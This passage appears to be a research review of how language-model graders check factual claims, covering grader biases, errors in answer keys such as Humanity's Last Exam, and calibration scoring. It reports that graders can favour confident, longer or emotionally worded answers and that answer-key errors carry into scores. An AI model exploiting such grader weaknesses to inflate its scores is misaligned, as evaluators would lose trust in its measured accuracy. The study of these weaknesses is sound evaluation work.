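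*DRNOISE* (2026) tested how research agents answer questions when true and false evidence conflict. One source stated a false answer directly, while the agent had to piece together the true answer from several records. Because the test was of agents rather than graders, any implications for graders are inferred.

| Evidence | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| False statement, truth scattered across records | 12 |
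| Same, but one source states the truth directly | 63 |
| False statement, all records supplied at once | 91 |
| All records supplied, no false statement | 100 |

GPT-5.4 could usually recognize that the false statement was wrong when it had all the records. When an agent had to search for them, the false statement often led it to stop searching too early. A grader might therefore do better if it had to gather several original sources before giving a verdict.

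A slanted search over genuine documents may be less harmful than a false document. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, had Llama 3.1 write imaginary fact-checks that supported a claim, refuted it or stayed neutral, then used each version to search for evidence. About half of the retrieved evidence was unique to one perspective, yet the final verdicts remained stable.

### Overlooking evidence

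Graders can also fail even when they have the right evidence. In Pavlíček and colleagues' main experiment, the searches covered small collections built from evidence that human annotators had chosen. One search delivered complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The grader, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, still labeled 34 claims "not found" when it should have labeled them supported or contradicted, although it had complete evidence for 33 of them.

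In 15 of those 33 cases, the grader abstained. In the other 18, it gave a verdict and the software's safety checks overturned it. In one of these, the claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The grader found the sentence that refuted the claim and correctly explained why it was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The software found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not found".

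On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, these checks lowered accuracy by six points to 65.0%, slightly below the 66% that answering "contradicted" every time would have scored. More elaborate search procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain, because the evidence was already available. Retrieval still mattered in realistic conditions. When the same system had to search all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

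*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers for testing graders that have source text. A grader sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the better answer both times, so guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's o1 did best of the 20 models tested, with 55.3%, but this is an average over very different tasks.

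| What made one answer better | o1 | GPT-4o | MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the source (questions) | 84.4% | 68.0% | 83.2% |
| Faithful to the source (summaries) | 59.2% | 50.8% | 70.4% |
| Rightly declined to answer | 48.4% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
| More concise (questions) | 15.3% | 12.9% | – |

The first two rows are closest to fact-checking, and o1 did much better than its average on the questions there. The third row is more worrying for safety evaluations because, when the source didn't contain the answer, o1 consistently preferred the honest refusal to an invented answer in fewer than half of the pairs.

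The usual remedies helped little. Panels of three graders rarely beat their best member, and voting over ten verdicts from one grader rarely helped. Giving graders the exact criterion instead of the full list of priorities brought only small gains. Training for reasoning raised one Llama model's average from 47.0% to 51.4%. Despite its small size, the specialised checker MiniCheck was 11 points better than o1 at recognising the faithful summary.

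Some models don't open the pages they find. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studied models that answer questions and check claims about facts that had recently changed. In August 2026, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed the claim that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive after one search, without opening any of the 18 results, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The claim checks closely resemble grading, but applying the results to graders is still an inference.

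Seven model set-ups then worked from identical search results. They answered without opening a page in 2.6% to 76.0% of cases. Those answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when a model opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to read further, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that reading helped.

A more direct experiment put the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt. This reduced the number of outdated sports claims that models accepted.

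| Model | Model had to find the page | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Repeating the instructions after each opened page fixed 41 of 157 failures (26%) on a harder task, which was to find the one outdated statement in a list. SAFE and VeriScore might also benefit from reading full pages instead of snippets, although full pages seldom helped in the small check of VeriScore's inconclusive claims.

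Graders also often pick a side when the evidence is mixed. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four graders 150 AVeriTeC claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting. The graders returned "supported" or "contradicted" on 21.3% to 48.0% of these claims, although the prompt explained the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples. When asked separately whether the evidence was mixed, two of the graders recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Having graders break the problem into parts reduced these errors, but partly because it led them to call one-sided evidence conflicting. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the true error rates could be different.

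### Favouring one's own family

Favouritism looks small where the criterion was correctness. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) had seven models grade short answers, including some of their own. Its strictest measure counts a case as self-preference only if a model passes its own answer and all six other graders reject it. Llama 3.1 8B showed a small bias of this kind, and the bias towards other models from the same family was smaller still. But this measure excludes any wrong answer that another grader also passes. The panel included close relatives of the tested models, which probably share some of their mistakes, so the measure would miss many errors shared across a family.

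Tests of general preference show a clearer effect. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare each other's answers, and collected 9,312 verdicts. Qwen supported its own family 16.0 points more than the others, and Yi showed no such preference. These gaps closely matched how good the models' answers were. A fair grader would also prefer the best model, so this measure does not separate favouritism from quality.

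Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different graders on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen grader and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, which had seemed unbiased. Across the four families, the difference averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Adjusting for human verdicts on the same answers did not reduce the effect. Graders predicted their own family's text more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it.

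The four families are all older open models, so the result may not apply to newer ones. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, looked for favouritism among its graders and found no strong pattern, but it measured whether responses were acceptable rather than accurate.

Choosing a grader from another model family is sensible, but it doesn't remove a general preference for AI writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while a Qwen grader rated GPT-5.2's reviews 2490 and the human ones 310, on a scale like the one used in chess. The grader also had trouble telling good analysis from plausible but incorrect statements.

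### Length and confident tone

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) used questions about images to separate correctness from detail. In the original data, the more informative answer was the worse one in only 32% of pairs, and graders were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was worse in half of the pairs, accuracy fell to just above chance. Much of the graders' original accuracy had come from choosing the more informative answer, which is usually the longer one. Graders that check text against retrieved passages may rely less on detail, since they can compare the answer with the passages.

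Most other evidence on length concerns quality. In ContextualJudgeBench, the concise answers averaged 116 tokens (word fragments) and the wordy ones 281, and o1 scored 15.3%, well below chance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested how well graders judge whether answers follow instructions. Stronger graders were less biased towards meaningless padding but still showed some bias, with the measure falling from 0.547 for a very small Qwen model to about 0.13 for stronger MiniMax models.

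Tone can strongly affect some graders. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language-model graders from 2026 were less biased overall. Both answers in each pair were meant to be factually correct, so the test doesn't show how often tone would make a grader pass a false one.

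There is even less evidence on whether graders favor confident wording. *Judging Against the Reference* lists a preference for answers without expressions of uncertainty as a known grader bias, but gives no figures. If this preference extends to factual grading, a model that states fabrications confidently could score higher than one that expresses doubt. Splitting answers into plainly worded claims, as SAFE does, should remove much of the tone and padding before grading, but none of these experiments measured how much that helps.

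## Audits of the references: gaps, errors and outdated entries

When a grader follows its answer key faithfully, as GPT-5 did even when the keys were false, any errors in the key carry over into the score. References do contain errors. The English Wikipedia contradicts itself on about 3% of its facts, and published research conflicts with perhaps 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in one prominent benchmark.

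### Wikipedia against itself

If two Wikipedia articles contradict each other, at least one is probably wrong, and noticing this takes no outside expert. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used this idea to estimate how many of the encyclopedia's facts are in doubt in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They call a fact inconsistent if anything else in Wikipedia contradicts it.

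The team's system, CLAIRE, is a language-model agent that has to keep looking for a passage that contradicts a claim, whereas a grader can stop once it finds one that supports it. CLAIRE alternates between searching and judging for up to ten steps, with 15 passages per search. It can also check whether two similar names belong to the same person, or ask for an explanation of a technical term. It then scores how likely a contradiction is, and a person decides whether there is one.

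The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's own article gave a birth date of February 1902, which makes him 34. A grader would mark the wrong age "supported" if it retrieved Niemeyer's article and "contradicted" if it retrieved Costa's.

Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from a copy of Wikipedia saved on 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them as possible contradictions and people confirmed 23, or 3.3%, with a 99% interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. That range implies between 38 million and 122 million contradictory facts across the whole encyclopedia. They write "at least 3.3%" in the abstract because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions, but this ignores sampling error, and the sample alone supports only "at least 1.6%".

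Nearly half of the flags were false alarms, and some cases are hard even for people to judge. One article put the 5-cent subway fare of 1904 at $2 in 2023 money and another put it at $1.70, a difference the annotators thought could be due to rounding. In a separate collection of 331 confirmed contradictions, 55% were about numbers, and 23% involved numbers that differed by a single unit, often a year. Telling a grader to ignore differences that small would also make it pass real errors of the same size.

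The study also gives figures by subject: 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life, 14.3% for society and social sciences, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. All five are above the overall rate of 3.3%, so they presumably include unconfirmed flags. Each figure also rests on few cases, because the study covers only 700 facts across many subjects. History is plausibly less reliable than mathematics, but I would not use these numbers to correct a score.

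Contradictions within a reference set a minimum error rate that a thorough grader will report. A model that had memorised Wikipedia perfectly would still contradict Wikipedia in about 3% of its claims. In the LLMpedia experiment, Wikipedia contradicted 1.2% of the model's claims, a rate low enough that Wikipedia's own inconsistencies could account for a good part of it.

Contradictions within Wikipedia also affect the tests that researchers use to validate graders. Semnani and colleagues found that other Wikipedia passages contradict 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in FEVEROUS, a collection of claims with verdicts based on Wikipedia. The figure was 4.0% for answers in AmbigQA, one of the datasets used to test SAGE. A grader that bases its verdict on one of the contradicting passages loses marks even though the verdict is defensible.

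Software can't yet find Wikipedia's inconsistencies reliably on its own, at least not with the models in the study. When CLAIRE, running on GPT-4o, compared an inconsistent fact with a consistent one, it gave the inconsistent one the higher score about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But with its help, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more contradictions per hour than with their usual tools, which included search engines and chatbots.

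### Subjects the encyclopedia covers thinly

Gaps are a bigger problem than contradictions for most scores. In the LLMpedia experiment, Wikipedia left about 25 times as many claims unsettled as it contradicted. CLAIRE doesn't measure gaps, since a missing fact can't contradict anything. Semnani and colleagues looked only at the English edition and left contradictions between language editions to later work. If an edition has little on a region, a model asked about that region will look less accurate than it is because of how "not found" claims are scored, as explained earlier.

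Some test builders avoid gaps in the corpus by choosing questions it can answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of built-in knowledge in which Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer and the questions reflect topics that many users ask about. No correct answer is then rejected because Wikipedia lacks the fact. But this narrows what the test covers, so a good score is no evidence of accuracy on obscure people or places, where a model may well invent more.

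### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions with fixed answers, built by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, and the best 550 questions won $500,000 in prizes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the benchmark's paper, describes how the questions were selected. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and questions that the models answered correctly were rejected. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and human reviewers reduced these to the final set.

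This filter is more likely to keep questions with wrong answers in the key, because a model that answers them correctly doesn't match the key, which makes the question look hard. If each of the 70,000 attempts were a separate question and 5% had a wrong key, nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass the filter. They would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers.

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had little time to catch errors in its answer key. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question, and the rules did not require a full accuracy check. The answers were also meant to be hard to look up, and Scale AI describes a later revision that removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. This makes the test harder for a model with a search engine,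 but it also removes the questions whose answers are easiest to verify.

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology answer keys of Humanity's Last Exam against published papers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the audit covered the 321 text-only questions in those subjects. FutureHouse used independent specialists and Crow, an agent based on its open-source literature-search system PaperQA2. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) had compared PaperQA2 with human experts at finding information in papers, summarising it and detecting contradictions.

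The audit used retrieval to check the official answers instead of a model's, and found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of them and supported around 50%. The other 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on how one read the question or the evidence. Roughly 50% to 70% of the official answers were sound, depending on how many of the nuanced ones were acceptable. If 30% are wrong, a chemist who answers every question correctly scores about 70%.

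The 30% figure is an estimate, not a count of proven errors, because FutureHouse used an agent it had built itself and a paper that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong. The figure is still hard to dismiss, since human specialists took part and the selection filter would be expected to produce a high error rate. FutureHouse also released a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, made up of the questions that passed.

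The benchmark's makers responded partly by treating the problem as disagreement among experts. A later revision of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) cites the audit and discusses how often experts disagree about the answers. The *Nature* version also mentions a public review period for correcting questions, though its abstract still describes each question as having "a known solution that is unambiguous and easily verifiable". Expert disagreement is a different fault from error, but it also makes a question of little use for ranking models.

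In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models then made eight attempts at each question, and in-house experts decided whether to accept it as written. For questions that looked repairable, two separate teams proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them.

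| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% can include questions revised to fix ambiguous wording or a faulty worked solution, so it is not a rate of wrong answers. After the revision, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If scores on the rest barely moved, between about a sixth and a third of the questions had such an error, which fits the FutureHouse estimate reasonably well.

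Some of the gain could be an artefact, because the in-house experts saw the models' answers before they decided. Changing the answer key to match what models tend to say will raise their scores whether or not the changes are correct. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, used the models' answers as supporting evidence and left the final decision to people. This reduces the risk but can't rule it out.

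By October 2026 the benchmark's makers had their own refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, replaced the original exam with it in its main index. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68%, scoring 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%. The knowledge questions may be harder, but a higher share of wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, and the announcement doesn't explain how the makers refined the questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a language model grades each answer by checking whether it matches the key. It would reject a correct answer wherever the key is still wrong.

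### SimpleQA Verified

Reference answers to easier questions also contain errors. OpenAI's SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), contains 4,326 short factual questions and became a standard test of models' built-in knowledge. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that some of SimpleQA's official answers were wrong and that it included too many questions of certain kinds. The new version keeps 1,000 of the original questions, some of them rewritten, and improves the instructions for the grader.

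All these changes were made at the same time, so we can't tell from a model's scores on the two versions how much the wrong answers had mattered. For a model that gets half of the questions right, the smaller set also increases the 95% margin of error from about ±1.5 points to ±3.1, so two models that differ by two points would be hard to tell apart. That is usually a good trade, because asking more questions reduces random error but doesn't correct errors in the answer key.

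*The FACTS Leaderboard* kept only questions that models found difficult. Like the filter in Humanity's Last Exam, this makes questions with wrong answer keys more likely to be kept. Its requirement that Wikipedia support each answer should catch many of these errors, but not those that Wikipedia itself contains. Answer keys can also be incomplete. For example, the lists of accepted answers in the EVOUNA dataset leave out some correct ones.

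### Retracted papers

Literature databases keep retracted papers, and language models seldom recognise them as retracted unaided. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted.

| Model | Retracted articles it failed to recognise |
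|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 72B | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 82% |

Models probably do worse on obscure retractions than on high-profile ones, which attract news coverage and should be easier. Even when a model correctly called an article retracted, it often gave the wrong reasons.

False alarms were rare. In a comparison set of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, titles and abstracts produced 28 false claims of retraction, and full texts produced 55. But retraction is also rare. If one paper in 1,000 has been retracted, a model with these error rates would correctly flag about 15 of the 100 retracted papers in a set of 100,000 and wrongly flag about 80 others, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

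A grader should therefore look up a paper's status instead of relying on the model's memory. The identifier checks described earlier already query a database for each paper, so this lookup is easy to add. If a cited paper has been retracted, the grader should set it aside and see what evidence remains. If there is no other source, the verdict should be "not found", because a retraction removes support for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

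Looking up retractions catches only papers whose flaws someone has already exposed. A study with invented data that nobody has challenged looks like any other paper to a grader. Comparing it with independent studies is probably the best defence.

### Claims on which the papers disagree

Honest studies also disagree with each other. Some claims in SciFact-Open had both supporting and contradicting abstracts, and the FutureHouse audit classed a fifth of the answers it checked as "nuanced". If a grader stops at the first relevant paper, its verdict on such a claim depends on the order of the search results.

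The simplest remedy is a separate verdict for conflicting evidence, as in OpenFC. Explaining this verdict in the prompt may not be enough to make graders use it, since those in Xu's experiment often picked a side anyway. It might help to ask graders whether the evidence is mixed before asking for a verdict, because two of the graders in that experiment recognised many of the conflicts when asked about them separately.

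Grading should also take into account how the tested model words its claim. "Some trials found a benefit" may be correct when "the drug works" is not, and a grader that treats both as the same claim will penalise the more careful model. A developer can report the score twice, once with contested claims counted as correct and once with them counted as wrong. If the two scores would lead to different conclusions about a model, a specialist should read the contested cases.

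Counting papers for and against is a poor way to settle a dispute, because several papers may come from one trial, as in the erenumab example, and a large trial and a small survey shouldn't get equal weight. Graders that report only the majority among the retrieved papers omit this information.

### When everyone reads the same wrong page

Semnani and colleagues point out that Wikipedia is training text for language models, a source for search-based systems and the origin of many answer keys. One wrong sentence can therefore reach the tested model, the grader and the answer key. If a model learned from the Niemeyer article that Costa was 29, and the grader retrieves the same article, the claim passes and the verdict gives no sign of a problem.

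Suppose the corpus is wrong about 3 facts in 100. When graded against it, a model that repeats the corpus exactly scores 100% despite being right only 97 times, while a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%.

A grader from another company could help with the shared mistakes discussed earlier, which come from the graders' built-in knowledge, but it doesn't help with an error in the reference page because it reads the same page. A second source helps only if it wasn't copied from the first, which is hard to establish on the open web because many pages repeat Wikipedia without naming it. The grader can check a fact like Costa's age without relying on the suspect sentence by calculating it from the birth date.

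Machine-written text makes circular sourcing worse. A model generates a false claim, someone publishes it, a search later retrieves it, and a grader marks the claim "supported". The audit by Topaz's group found that invented references have already appeared in published biomedical papers, though it didn't show how many came from language models. LLMpedia, which has a million articles generated from one small model's memory, shows how easily the amount of machine-written text could grow.

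It is much less clear how often such text misleads a grader. A search engine may rank it low, and a grader that prefers original sources would often pass over it. The risk is probably greatest for obscure claims, where one invented page may be the only result. Limiting the corpus to texts from before a certain date would keep out more recent fabricated text, but it would also leave out newer knowledge.

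### A frozen copy or a live search

A frozen corpus is a copy of a reference source saved on a known date. Graders can check every model's answers against the same evidence, and anyone with the copy can repeat the grading or look for mistakes in the corpus. Semnani and colleagues used a frozen Wikipedia for this reason.

The copy starts to go out of date immediately. A grader that uses the Wikipedia copy from November 2024 would presumably accept Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive and reject the new one, Enrique Lores. That copy also predates the 2026 study of scarring in Greenland shark hearts, so a more up-to-date model would look less accurate on both subjects.

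Test builders can reduce this problem by choosing facts that don't change or by putting a date in the question, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* requires. For example, the answer to "Who ran PayPal in November 2024?" won't change. This works for short questions written in advance, but in a long answer the model chooses what to mention and often leaves out the date. The grader would have to judge each claim as of the day the copy was saved, and should mark claims about anything later as "not found".

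Corrections to the corpus can also make a test outdated. WikiContradict, a 2024 dataset, drew its examples from passages that Wikipedia editors had tagged as inconsistent. Semnani and colleagues found that editors had since resolved many of the tagged cases. A grader that searched Wikipedia live would find no contradiction in those cases and would lose marks for accurately reporting the corrected text.

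Live search keeps up with such changes, but nobody can repeat it exactly. When Badshah and colleagues reran their searches months later, many of the top results had changed. Their old thresholds still worked, so unstable results don't necessarily spoil the overall figures. But they make it hard to tell whether a particular verdict changed because of the grader, the search engine or the page. They also make it harder to compare models tested months apart, because the models' answers are checked against different evidence.

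A developer can get some of both advantages by searching live and saving every retrieved page with its date, so that others can check each verdict against what the grader read. The saved pages work less well as a corpus for the next model, which will make different claims and need other pages. To compare two models fairly, it would be better to rerun the live search for both in the same week. Keeping a set of dated questions with a frozen corpus as well would show whether the grader has changed.

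## Grading whether stated confidence is justified

Errors and gaps in a reference can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident, and a developer who corrects for this apparent overconfidence may cause the model to withhold good answers. Long answers are harder to grade because models often express doubt in words such as "probably". A simpler approach is to deduct points for wrong answers and see whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know.

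### The Brier score with right and wrong labels

Suppose a model gives three answers with confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and only the first two are right. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is

[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36) / 3 ≈ 0.14.

A model that stated 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever the outcomes. Lower is better, so the first model's confidence is more informative.

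Now suppose the answer key omits the second answer, so the grader marks it wrong. The squared gap for that answer rises from 0.04 to 0.64 and the score rises to 0.34, so the model that always states 50% appears better calibrated. In this example one label in three is wrong, which is about the error rate of a common grading method in a recent experiment.

### How wrong labels lead to the wrong choice

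Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran that experiment in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B, answered general-knowledge questions and then stated the probability that each answer was correct. A developer can use these probabilities as stated or first adjust them, for example with a curve fitted to labelled answers. If only 70% of the answers given at 95% confidence are right, the curve can turn 95% into 70%. Feng and colleagues compared the raw probabilities with several fitted curves and with a constant, which gives every answer the same confidence. For each model and dataset, they kept the rule with the lowest Brier score.

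Exact matching supplied the labels used to fit and choose the rules. It accepts an answer only if the wording matches a reference answer, apart from formatting. People then labelled 180 answers to held-out test questions, judging 141 of them right or wrong. Nearly all the others were refusals to answer. The table shows the Brier score of the chosen rules minus that of raw confidence, so a negative number means the chosen rules did better.

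| Labels | Pilot (141 answers) | New questions (144 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | −0.239 | −0.121 |
| People | +0.103 (0.033 to 0.166) | +0.017 (−0.031 to 0.060) |

In the pilot, the chosen rules scored 0.239 points better than raw confidence when answers were graded by exact matching, but 0.103 points worse under human labels. Exact matching missed 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so it put the models' accuracy at 48% instead of 82%. A curve fitted to labels like these makes a model seem far less sure than it should be. Many of the missed answers were paraphrases, but some of the answer keys were also faulty. One gave only the end point of a river when the question also asked for its source.

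Suppose a system shows users only the answers with at least 80% confidence. For every 100 answers, the chosen rules would withhold 57 more correct answers than raw confidence would, but only 8 more wrong ones.

The effect was much smaller on new questions, where the difference of 0.017 could be due to chance. The difference was clearer, at 0.051, when refusals counted as failures. The pilot therefore shows that bad labels can reverse the choice, but not that they often do.

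### Which grading errors matter

A short derivation explains the reversal. For one answer, let a and b be the confidences that two rules assign, y the true outcome (1 or 0) and s the grader's label. Judged by the grader's label, the difference between the rules' squared gaps is

(a − s)² − (b − s)² = a² − b² − 2s(a − b).

Judged by the true outcome, the difference is the same expression with y in place of s. Subtracting one from the other gives the shift that the grader causes:

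shift = −2(a − b)(s − y).

The shift in the overall comparison is the average over all answers.

For one correct answer in the pilot, a fitted curve gave a confidence of 0.72 and the raw confidence was 1.00. Exact matching marked the answer wrong, so the shift was

−2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56.

With the true outcome, the squared gaps are about 0.08 for the curve and 0 for raw confidence, so raw confidence is better by 0.08. With the wrong label, they are 0.52 and 1, so the curve looks better by 0.48. The wrong label therefore shifts the comparison by 0.56 in the curve's favour.

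A false rejection always favours the less confident rule, while a false acceptance favours the more confident one. A mistake has no effect on the comparison if both rules give the answer the same confidence. In the pilot, exact matching made 48 mistakes among 141 answers, all of them false rejections, so nothing offset their effect. The total shift was 0.239 + 0.103 = 0.342. To produce a shift that large, the chosen rules must have been about 0.5 less confident than the raw figures, on average, on those 48 answers.

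A grader's overall error rate can't show whether the grader will mislead a developer about confidence. Feng and colleagues illustrated this with a language-model grader that led to the wrong choice for one model on one dataset. They shuffled the grader's mistakes among answers with the same true label, which kept the number of each kind of mistake the same but changed which answers were misgraded. The grader still led to the wrong choice in only 8.2% of the shuffles. Averaging repeated runs of a grader reduces its random mistakes but not the ones it makes every time.

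### FactForm and the EVOUNA test

Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, that accepts an answer if it matches the answer key and looks for other evidence if it doesn't. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone. A second model call turns the retrieved passages into a short factual note, or records that they don't settle the question. Neither step uses the answer being graded, so a wrong answer can't influence the search as it could in SAGE's later rounds. FactForm can also reuse the note to grade every model's answer to that question on the same evidence.

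The grading model then fills in a fixed form, and a program converts its choices into a score.

| What the form records | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer matches the key | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts it | 0 |
| Note silent, answer less precise than the key | 0.85 |
| Note silent, answer gives only some of the items requested | 0.6 |
| Note silent, answer different from the key | 0.75, 0.5 or 0 |
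| Several candidate answers and no choice between them | 0.25 |
| No real answer | 0 |

When the note has no relevant information and the answer differs from the key, the score depends on whether the grader, using its built-in knowledge, believes the answer is correct, believes it is incorrect, or is unsure. A false statement directly about what the question asks cuts the score to a quarter. The resulting score makes up 90% of the final score, and the other 10% is the grader's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

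For a question about the largest city in Ohio, the answer key still listed Cleveland, so a grader that relied on it rejected the correct answer, Columbus. FactForm's note supported Columbus, and the answer scored 1.00. FactForm also made mistakes, such as accepting 9 instead of 8 as the Beaufort number for a gale because a note about the wind scale was loosely worded.

The main test used 998 answers from EVOUNA, a dataset of answers by five older systems, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two people labelled 400 of the answers, looking up the facts themselves. The 400 included all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with graders that used only the answer key, so the analysis weighted the answers to correct for the overrepresentation of disagreements. The annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.74 overall but only 0.50 on the disputed answers. They estimated that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks incorrect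 were in fact correct.

The next table compares FactForm with the most accurate of the eight other graders, a language model that marks answers right or wrong using the key. Balanced error is the average of the other two rows.

| | FactForm | Right-or-wrong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Average score given to wrong answers | 0.073 | 0.027 |
| Average shortfall from 1 on correct answers | 0.082 | 0.198 |
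| Balanced error | 0.077 | 0.112 |

FactForm has a lower balanced error than the simpler grader because it rejects far fewer correct answers, but it also gives wrong answers nearly three times as much credit. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the simpler grader would be better if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 2.5 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

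The sample probably favours FactForm somewhat, because EVOUNA had marked about half of the answers incorrect. Where the key is complete, checking against it is hard to improve on. The simpler grader did better on the answers EVOUNA had marked correct, with a balanced error of 0.192 compared with 0.244.

Wikipedia also accounts for only part of the improvement. Without the note, FactForm's balanced error was 0.087, still well below 0.112, so most of the gain came from the form and the grader's built-in knowledge. The gain may depend on the grading model. With GPT-6.1 Terra in place of DeepSeek, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 on the answers that every grader scored, while the three language-model graders that used only the key had errors of about 0.05. That difference could be due to chance, but FactForm showed no advantage.

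There is little evidence so far that FactForm leads to better choices of confidence rule. Using it led to the best rule in the pilot and on the later questions, but Feng and colleagues had used those answers to develop it. On the EVOUNA answers, it led to the same slightly inferior rule as six of the eight other graders. Only exact matching and a similar word-overlap measure led to a clearly bad choice.

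### Confidence in long answers

FactForm grades short answers to questions about a single topic. A request such as "tell me about Greenland sharks" doesn't determine which facts the model will mention, so a search based on the question alone would miss many of them. Some researchers therefore attach a confidence to each part of a long answer. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to state a confidence for every sentence and compares it with the sentence's factuality score. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model states a probability for each claim, and an external source is used to label whether the claim is correct. The system can then use the probabilities to decide which claims to keep.

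Leaving out doubtful claims makes an answer more accurate but less informative. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) treats such omissions as a form of abstention and also considers making a claim less specific. For example, a model unsure of the exact age at which a shark matures could write that it does so "after many decades".

In ordinary writing, models express confidence in words, so a grader has to convert them into numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks a model to choose from ten phrases with preset meanings, such as "likely" for 60–70% and "almost certain" for 90–100%. In free text, the grader first has to find the hedge. The instructions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) include hedges as informal as "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind".

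These phrases don't have exact meanings. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore gives each hedge a spread of values, based on how confident several language models think it sounds. If a phrase has an average meaning m and a variance v, the expected squared gap for a claim with outcome y is

(m − y)² + v.

A vague phrase therefore scores worse than a precise one with the same average meaning. For example, if "probably" means 70% on average with a standard deviation of 15 points, the vagueness adds about 0.02 to the score.

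A model may also use hedges that don't reflect its own confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research that often found such mismatches, and notes that the meaning of "I think" and "probably" depends heavily on context. Checking accuracy alone can't reveal this mismatch, since a model might be right 70% of the time when it writes "probably" even though its internal confidence is quite different. For a reader deciding how much to trust the answer, whether the hedges match the model's accuracy matters more than whether they match its internal confidence.

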